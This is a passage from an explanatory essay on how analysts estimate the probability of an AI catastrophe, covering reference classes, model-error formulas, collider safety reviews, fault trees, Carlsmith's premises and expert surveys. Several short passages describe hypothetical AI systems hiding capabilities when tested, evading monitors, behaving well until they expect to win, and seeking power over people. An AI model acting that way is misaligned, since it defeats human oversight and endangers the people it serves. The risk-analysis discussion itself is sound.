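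A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an article that explains Davidson's method, called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson said that his results depended on subjective choices and that he didn't need research to be literally a series of trials. The method at least shows where the answer comes from. Suppose Ada thinks the first release of a certain kind of model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and Bill thinks the chance is 1 in a million. After 100 harmless releases, Davidson's formula lowers Ada's estimate for the next release to 1 in 200 and Bill's to 1 in 1,000,100. Their estimates still differ by a factor of about 5,000, almost entirely because they started with different estimates.

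### Which past cases count?

People usually get a starting figure like Ada's or Bill's from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that seem similar. But every event belongs to many classes. An insurer estimating whether a 60-year-old man will live to 80 can look at 60-year-old men, at smokers, or at people who swim every morning, and the man may be all three. The insurer can at least find thousands of people in each class and some who belong to all of them. Nothing comparable exists for AGI, and the classes that people propose lead to very different estimates.

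One reference class is new technologies. Suppose a historian lists 1,000 major inventions. None has wiped out humanity, so Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 0.1% chance of doing so. But most of those inventions could not have killed everyone, so their record is little evidence that AGI is safe. If the historian keeps only technologies that might conceivably wipe out humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, she may be left with two. The rule then gives 25%, mostly because the list is so short.

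Another class is species. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, but they had a long time to get there. A mammal species typically lasts something like a million years, which works out at a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of dying out in any given century. People worried about AGI would say that the relevant species are those that had to share the world with a more capable rival. When modern humans spread out of Africa, there were at least three other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, and all of them are gone. After *s* events in *n* trials, Laplace's rule gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three extinctions out of three give 80%. (Researchers still argue about how far our ancestors were to blame, and some of the Neanderthals' genes survive in people alive today.)

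Encounters between unequal powers are a third class. The Aztec and Inca states fell within a few years of the Spaniards' arrival, while Japan met far stronger navies in the nineteenth century and kept its independence. Suppose a historian collects 50 such encounters and finds that the weaker society lost its independence in 40 and had no survivors in one. The rule would give 79% for loss of control and 4% for extinction, so even within one class, the estimate depends heavily on which outcome is being estimated.

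These figures run from 0.01% per century to 80%, and each reference class leaves out something one side considers essential. Ploughs and missiles could not make their own plans, and people worry about AGI because it could. But Neanderthals did not design modern humans, test them before release or decide how many to make, and a sceptic can reasonably say that this difference matters more than any resemblance.

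Davidson advised using several classes and weighting each by its relevance. For the arrival of AGI he tried four. One was technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, for which he found 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all his arguments of this kind fairly weak. Weighting helps less when the classes give probabilities as far apart as they do for catastrophe. Someone who gives 90% of the weight to the 0.1% from inventions and 10% to the 80% from extinct humans gets about 8%. If she gives the extinct humans only 1% of the weight, she gets 0.9%. Nearly all of her answer comes from the weight she gives the extinct humans, and she has no past cases from which to work out that weight. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* bases part of its argument on this problem.

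Knowing little about an event is not a reason to give it a probability near the middle. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed treated his ignorance as if it were evidence that the eruption was fairly likely.

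### What asteroids have that AGI lacks

Nobody has ever seen an asteroid kill a billion people, but scientists can estimate how often one might. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert figure of about one in a billion per year for a large impact. Such a figure can be credible because small impacts are common. Pebbles burn up in the atmosphere every night, larger rocks occasionally explode over a city, and craters on the Earth and the Moon record still larger impacts. Astronomers can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases and check the pattern against sizes they have observed. The same law of gravity applies to pebbles and large asteroids. Astronomers can also search for the next large asteroid with a telescope, which gives them much better evidence than an average over past centuries.

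Even for asteroids, the data cover only part of the risk. As titotal points out, we can estimate the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit the Earth, but we have no data on how well people would deflect it.

Extrapolation is much less reliable without physics to support it. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that each tenfold increase in deaths made attacks rarer by a steady ratio. When titotal extended this trend line from the largest attacks on record to the whole human population, it gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. He advised readers not to take this estimate seriously. The trend held over about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and he had to extend it over another seven. A very slight downward curve in the line would make the estimate at least a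 thousand times lower. The slope had also changed a great deal during the 50 years, and new weapons could change it again.

AI has caused fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved existing systems. Extrapolating from them would probably imply a minuscule chance of extinction, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from AGI. Small failures also might not lead smoothly to large ones, because a system trying to escape human control might cause no trouble until it predicted that it would succeed. If AI systems did behave this way, an absence of medium-sized accidents would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for asteroids, which don't change their behavior when observed. Whether AI systems would behave this way is disputed.

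### Records that only survivors can read

A species' historical record can never include its own extinction. Suppose a thousand inhabited planets adopt a technology that destroys 99% of the planets that use it. A century later, historians on the ten surviving planets find no extinction in their records, just as they would if the technology were perfectly safe. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the way evidence reaches us filters out the cases that would have shown the danger.

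Philosophers disagree about how much to discount such a record. Some argue that survivors can't use it to tell whether they were safe or lucky, because they would find a clean record either way. But a man who walks away unhurt from a firing squad of twelve marksmen surely has good reason to think they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. This suggests that a planet's survival can also be evidence about the risk it faced.

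Smaller disasters avoid most of this problem, since a plague that killed half of humanity would leave many survivors to record it. The effect matters little for AGI at present, because there is no record to distort. It would matter if people had lived with AGI for thirty years and someone cited their survival as proof that it was safe. Failed attempts by AI systems to take control, or a careful search that found none, would then be better evidence than survival alone.

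### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even with no past cases to count, people can calculate a probability from a theory, as physicists do. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg think it would be naive to adopt the result as our own estimate. If a report finds that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion, the scientists who wrote it have only worked out how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound, and they could have made a mistake.

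Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound, and read the upright bar as "given". Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

The report supplies only P(*X*|*A*). Suppose that the argument looks very solid, so we put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. Suppose too that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if there were a flaw, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 as well. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million:

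P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about a thousand times the number in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the explanation would almost certainly be that the scientists had made a mistake, rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred. The formula also covers a report that declares a catastrophe impossible. In that case P(*X*|*A*) is zero, but P(*X*) can still be above zero because the report's argument may be wrong.

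To check whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess at the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large database of biomedical research was about 6 in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The fact that many flawed papers are never retracted suggests a higher figure. However, some of the evidence may be less relevant, since many flaws don't change a paper's conclusion and retraction rates in medicine may not apply to physics.

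To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case, for instance by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The argument is sound if the theory is adequate (*T*), the model is adequate (*M*) and the calculations are correct (*C*). They ask for "adequate" and not "true" because Newton's physics is good enough for most asteroids even though Einstein improved on it. If mistakes in arithmetic are independent of the rest, then

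P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*)

Each part has failed in practice:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of the drugs they give, although lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts do better, and suggest 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.
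- **Model.** In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They understood the relevant physics but had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.
- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth, and the true age is more than a hundred times greater.

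The weak point of arguments about AGI is the theory, much as it was for Kelvin, and seldom the arithmetic. There is no established theory of what a system much more capable than people would try to do, and what we don't know could favour either side.

### The collider

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a real case. In 1999 some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider could produce, without destroying them. A detailed version of this argument put the risk from the Brookhaven collider below 2 in a billion per year.

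That argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The same arithmetic applies to any long chain of reasoning, including step-by-step models of an AI catastrophe. The argument did have a gap. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, since observers always find that their own planet has survived. They repaired the gap by using the date of the Earth's formation as evidence. If such disasters were common, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before many planets had been destroyed, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so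 the flaw had not hidden a large risk. But the correction relied on a complex model of planet formation, which could also be wrong.

The next worry was that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might make a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to create one. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the new collider could. In 2003 a group at CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, replied that any black hole would evaporate at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. A pioneer of the theory questioned this process in 2004, and CERN asked for new work. The resulting paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, came out in 2008, shortly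 before the collider started.

Johnson says the sequence could be read as a search for arguments to support a conclusion already reached, though he doesn't conclude that the collider was dangerous. He quotes a CERN theorist who called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". According to a 2007 article he cites, CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small, which breaks Cromwell's rule.

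Ord and colleagues worked out how confident anyone would need to be to approve the collider. Suppose that society, then about 6.5 billion people, would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 deaths for the sake of the physics. The chance of a serious flaw, P(not *A*), multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(*X*|not *A*), must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If we generously put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment of the collider's safety.

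They stressed that these numbers were only illustrations, and the result is very sensitive to them. Someone who put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million would calculate an expected loss of less than one death and switch the machine on. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but that is weak evidence of its safety. Ten years without a disaster rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a yearly risk above about 26%, and no one would be here to report a disaster if one had happened. Physicists who are confident in the collider's safety have to rely on the arguments for it.

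### How far the formula goes

The weakest point in the method is P(*X*|not *A*), which is itself a guess. In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, Ord and colleagues set it at 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the overall probability would be 2 in a billion, close to the report's figure. If it were 10%, the overall probability would be 1 in 10,000. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust the report's figure but doesn't provide a replacement. Nor does a flaw in an argument make its conclusion false. A faulty proof that the moon isn't made of cheese is no reason to think that it is. A sensible value for P(*X*|not *A*) is the probability someone would give the catastrophe without having seen the report, which brings back the problem of reference classes.

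Johnson avoids guessing the risk by using the chance that an assessment is flawed as a rough upper bound. He borrows error rates of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 from other sciences. As with the rule of three, the true figure could be far lower than the bound. Many of the errors behind the 1 in 10 rate were rounding or copying mistakes, which would rarely cause an assessment to call a deadly machine safe.

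Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, even if it raises every tiny probability. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel. They also accept that some very small probabilities are reliable, such as the odds of winning a lottery, because the organisers know how the draw works and can check it against thousands of previous draws. Applying the formula to their own paper weakens their conclusion less than one might expect. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right still raises the overall probability to about one in ten million.

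Another objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that it could in general. Doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion only because almost any alternative is higher, and by the same reasoning it lowers an estimate close to 100%. Suppose someone is 80% sure of an argument that AGI is 99% likely to kill everyone, and would put the chance at 10% without it. Her overall probability should be about 81%. If she is only 50% sure of the argument, it should be about 55%. To reach 99% overall, she would have to be almost certain that the argument is sound, and arguments about machines that nobody has built rarely deserve that much trust.

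The same calculation applies to a confident sceptic. Suppose he argues that AI cannot cause human extinction because AI systems are tools that people will always be able to switch off. If he is 95% sure that this argument is right, and would put the chance of extinction at 2% if it were wrong, his overall probability should be 0.1% rather than zero.

The formula is much less useful for estimates in between, such as Hubinger's 10%. If he is 50% sure of the reasoning behind it, his probability could fall to 5.5% or rise to 20%, depending on whether he would say 1% or 30% without that reasoning. His 10% is therefore not enough to show that he ignored model error.

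Scientists can reduce the chance that their whole case is flawed by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The one-in-a-billion report's revised probability then drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano took a similar approach to black holes. They argued that any black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If it did lose its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

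But the flaws have to be independent, and they often aren't. If a mistake in the first argument makes a mistake in the second 10% likely, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if the flaws were independent. Johnson notes that all five members of the group CERN set up to assess the collider's safety came from its own theory division, so they could easily have shared a blind spot. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the work, and that one team attack the case for safety while another defends it.

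An AI company could argue that its system is safe by citing tests of what the system can do, tests of how it behaves, and a separate system that monitors it for signs of trouble. These three arguments may not be independent. If the system could recognise a test and hide what it was able to do, both kinds of test would fail together, and if the monitor was a copy of the same system, it might fail with them.

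## Breaking an AI catastrophe into steps

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident before one had happened at any American power plant. They divided the accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a pump that won't start, which happen often enough to be counted. This approach is called *probabilistic risk assessment*, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

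### Trees for reactors

A *fault tree* begins with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Take a made-up reactor whose emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if neither the grid nor a diesel generator supplies electricity. Say that each pump fails to start 1% of the time, the grid is down 1% of the time, and the generator fails to start 5% of the time. Where several things must all go wrong, the engineers multiply. Both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and both power supplies fail with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Where either of two things is enough, the engineers add the probabilities and subtract the overlap:

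P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A*)P(*B*)

This gives about 6 chances in 10,000 that the cooling fails when the operators need it.

The tree also shows where to spend money. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a *minimal cut set* as the smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident. The made-up reactor has two, the failure of both pumps and the failure of both power supplies. A third pump would barely help, because most of the risk comes from the power supplies. A second generator would cut the total risk from about 6 in 10,000 to a little over 1 in 10,000.

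An *event tree* starts with an initial event and works forwards through what could follow. Suppose a large pipe in a nuclear reactor breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The tree branches according to whether the cooling works, and again according to whether the containment building holds. If the cooling fails with probability 0.0006 and the building fails in one meltdown out of ten, the chance in any year that a pipe break leads to a radioactive release is 0.001 × 0.0006 × 0.1, or 6 in 100 million. Nobody could measure such a small chance by watching reactors, but tests and maintenance records can supply much of the data needed to estimate it.

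Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. In the made-up reactor, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that takes out both power supplies would triple the probability of losing all power.

### What changes with AI

Jackson and colleagues point out that the method works best when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. They doubt anyone can do this for AI systems, because people use them for almost anything, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

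Estimating failure rates is as big a problem. A manufacturer can estimate a pump's failure rate by running 10,000 of them until they break, but nobody has a similar count of how often training leaves an AI system with a goal its developers didn't want. A rate measured on today's systems also might not hold for more capable ones.

Analysts can still draw the tree, but they have to use credences where a reactor engineer would use failure rates. Jackson and colleagues describe one adaptation of the method in which assessors give a risk band and record their assumptions, so that nobody mistakes a guess for a measurement.

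### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is an early one, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. It divides the path from such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each credence in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

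| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
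| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two premises practically certain, but accepts his original probabilities for the other four, would multiply only those four and get about 10%.

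Carlsmith reached his 40% for the fifth premise by weighing considerations on both sides, which shows the kind of judgment that goes into each number. He thought a system that sought power might well fail to get it. Being better than people at some things does not make a system capable of everything. It might need computing power, money and factories that it could not acquire unnoticed, and its opponents would have AI systems of their own. Early failures might also frighten governments into banning the most dangerous systems. But capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from those failures. Safer systems might cost more or do less, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. A system might also behave well for years after its release because it did not yet expect to win.

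### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other end. They ask how humanity might survive, and name four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

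They picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, each a layer of protection with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. To find the probability of destruction, they multiply the chance that the barriers fail by the chance that a ban fails given that the barriers failed, and so on. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, that probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

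The estimated probability of destruction depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who gives each of the four layers a 90% chance of working gets 0.01%, while someone who gives each layer a 10% chance gets 66%. Their estimates of the chance that any one layer fails differ by a factor of nine, but their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the optimist's figures are too high. Companies are putting a lot of money and talent into AI, which makes a scientific barrier less likely to hold. A ban would require every country to give up something it wants. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and people will be trying to control them. Oversight would have to keep working for as long as dangerous systems existed. In a simpler calculation, they suppose there is an 80% chance that barriers or a ban will stop powerful AI.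 To keep the overall risk below 5%, the other two layers together must then have more than a 75% chance of saving us.

A sceptic can reply that the four stories may not be the only ones. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an extra layer called "other", though they doubt it would justify optimism. If it had a 50% chance of working after the rest had failed, it would halve every estimate of the risk.

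The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. In his scheme, humanity survives if any one of the six premises is false, so each premise corresponds to a survival story. But Carlsmith's readers can simply remain unconvinced by any step towards disaster, whereas Cappelen and colleagues ask optimists to explain which layer will hold and why. The two results also answer different questions, because Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

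### How the structure drives the answer

Suppose someone is reluctant to go above 80% for any claim about the future, so she assigns 80% to each step leading to a catastrophe. She would give the catastrophe a probability of 0.8³, or 51%, if it were described in three steps, but only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, if it were described in ten. To be consistent, she would have to give each of the ten smaller steps about 94%, and few people adjust that carefully. An AI company could use the same habit to make its risk look lower by listing more safeguards. Four safeguards that each have a 50% chance of failing leave a risk of 6.25%, while eight leave 0.4%.

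Lists of alternative routes have the opposite effect. If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With a hundred routes at 1% each, it is 63%. People find it hard to assign a vividly described possibility a probability much below 1%, so a writer can raise the total by describing more of them. Some of the routes may also be the same one under different names. But leaving routes out makes the total too low. Carlsmith's 5% covers only the risk from AI systems that seek power, not all risk from AI. If misuse of AI added an independent 5% risk, the combined risk would be nearly 10%.

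Correlation can matter more than either. Suppose Maya thinks the optimist, who gives every layer of safety a 90% chance of working, and the pessimist, who gives every layer 10%, are equally likely to be right. If the optimist is right, the risk of all four layers failing is 0.01%, and if the pessimist is right, it is 66%. Maya's probability of destruction is the average of the two, 33%. Multiplying her 50% chance of failure for each of the four layers would give only 6.25%, because it wrongly treats the failures as independent.

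Simple multiplication gave the wrong answer because the failure of one layer is evidence about the rest. If the scientific barriers failed, Maya would become 90% confident that the pessimist is right, and she would raise her chance that a ban fails from 50% to 82%. The later layers would then fail with probabilities of about 89% and 90%, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.9 is again 33%. Both Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. ask for conditional probabilities like these, but people filling in the numbers can easily forget to update at every step.

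The dependence between layers can also reduce the risk, because a failure in one layer can make another more likely to hold. For example, an AI system that tried to seize power and failed might scare governments into a ban that they would never have agreed to otherwise.

### Which average?

Maya's 33% is odd because she is sure that neither expert would endorse it. People who are unsure about a risk often face the same problem of deciding what to do with a range of possible risk levels.

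An entry to an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, applied this question to a version of Carlsmith's chain. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, who each gave a probability for every step. Combined in the usual ways, their answers put the risk of catastrophe between 10% and 50%. The essay then treated the true probability of each step as unknown. It drew one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the answers together and repeated this many times. Most of the products were small, because one low number makes the whole product low. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, and it concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

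The dispute is about the 1.6%, which is a geometric average. To see why the choice of average matters, suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% | 3.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.001^0.9 × 0.3^0.1 | about 0.18% |
| Median | the middle of the distribution | 0.1% |

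A single decision based on expected value should use the arithmetic mean. Imagine 1,000 planets in this position. About one catastrophe happens among the 900 where the risk is 0.1%, and about 30 happen among the 100 where it is 30%. Someone who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on therefore faces about a 31 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If she could remove the risk by giving up 1% of what she would lose in a catastrophe, she should do it. If she used the median or the geometric mean, she would decline and be worse off on average.

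The contest entry's random draws could not lower the expected risk either. When the draws for different steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means. The drop to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average. (Geometric averages can be useful for combining several people's forecasts into one. But once someone has settled on her own credences in the possible risks, the laws of probability tell her how to average them.)

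The entry was right that when a risk is probably tiny but possibly huge, finding out which is valuable. In the example, a reliable test would let the planet's inhabitants take the precaution only where the risk was 30%. They would then bear the precaution's burden, equal to 1% of the loss from a catastrophe, a tenth of the time, and live with a 0.1% risk the rest of the time. Their total expected loss would be 0.19% of the loss from a catastrophe, compared with 1% without the test. The entry recommended that funders spend more on such research, and did not claim that a low central estimate made the danger negligible.

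The arithmetic mean has its own weakness: it depends heavily on the least certain part of the estimate, which anyone using the mean has to defend. Nearly all of the 3.1% comes from the 10% chance of a high risk, and if that chance were 5%, the mean would fall by almost half.

### Models with data behind them

Hacking gives analysts more to count than AI takeovers do, because criminals already attack companies and some of their attacks leave records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They followed the method set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which compares the harm with AI to the harm without it. Each model multiplies four factors:

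expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they split it into steps. They multiply the probabilities where every step is necessary, and use the "or" formula where any one of several techniques would be enough.

Small changes compound here too. Suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised the loss per success by 10%, and the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the success rate by 20% each, the expected loss would rise to about $19 million a year.

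The baseline figures came from threat reports, case studies and expert review. For the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues invited estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking tasks. For the other models, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

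With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing. They rose further with a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in the tests. No single factor drove the increases across all the models.

The figures are fragile. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates implied increases in total risk sometimes more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. In two models, AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts predicted that clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers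 the mean even if the middle of the range stays the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will let critics identify which ones are wrong, which isn't possible with a rating of "high risk". Even the baselines are uncertain, because attackers don't announce failed attacks and victims often don't report attacks. The models estimate money lost to hackers, so they provide little evidence about extinction.

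### Writing the disaster first

A model can only cover disasters that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes to find more of them by splitting the work between two groups. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The first team combines these estimates with what has happened in the world, publishes the result and writes another story.

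The idea comes from terrorism insurance. An American government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered nearby. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

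In the simplest mathematical version, disasters of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year and each causes an average loss of ξ, so the expected yearly loss is λξ. Someone who relies only on past disasters would set λ at zero for any kind that has never happened. The stories are meant to correct that. Carpenter and colleagues think they could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vaguely feared disaster may seem less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen.

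But each added detail makes a story less probable, even though it often makes the story feel more believable. A bomb at a given corner is less likely than a bomb somewhere in Atlanta. Underwriters therefore need to price the whole class of similar disasters, and somebody has to decide how broad that class is. The Atlanta exercise was also mainly about losses, which insurers know how to estimate. For an AI takeover, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, and underwriters have no claims history to help them.

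### What the modellers can't yet do

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the unsolved problems in modelling AI risk, including how to handle correlations between uncertain quantities. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most models treat all the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every correlation might add more guesses than it removes, which the workshop report gives as a reason to keep models small. Participants also doubted that more detail helps when the data are poor, because it can make a guess look precise.

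They also worried about coverage. A model of a few chosen scenarios leaves out the rest, so its total may be only a lower bound on the risk. That can be good enough for deciding which safeguard to fund first, but it is much less useful to a regulator checking that a system is safe, who needs to know how high the risk might be. Using language models as experts raises another difficulty, because they would be helping to estimate the danger from systems like themselves.

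Many participants favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Even if two models' estimates of the yearly damage differed by a factor of ten, both could still show that one safeguard would prevent more damage than another, which is enough information for some decisions.

The hardest problem is checking whether the models are right. Flood insurers can compare their predictions with later floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes to compare a model with, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test some parts of a model, though not the step in which AI systems disempower humanity. For example, they can give novice hackers access to an AI system, set them a task and see whether their success rate matches the one in the model.

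## What experts, forecasters and AI models estimate

Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of his six premises himself. Other researchers have asked thousands of people, and more recently AI models, for a single estimate of the chance of the whole disaster. The answers range from 0% to 100%, partly because respondents disagree and partly because researchers asked different groups different questions.

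### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked roughly half of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

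The remaining respondents saw one of two other wordings. One added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. IFLScience reported that between 38% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of 10% or more. The question about control drew higher answers even though it covered only one route to disaster, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to picture.

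AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied, which left 1,580 after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. On the general question the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

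The median had doubled in just over a year, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. With all three wordings combined, 51% of the researchers gave 10% or more, barely enough to put the median at 10%. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

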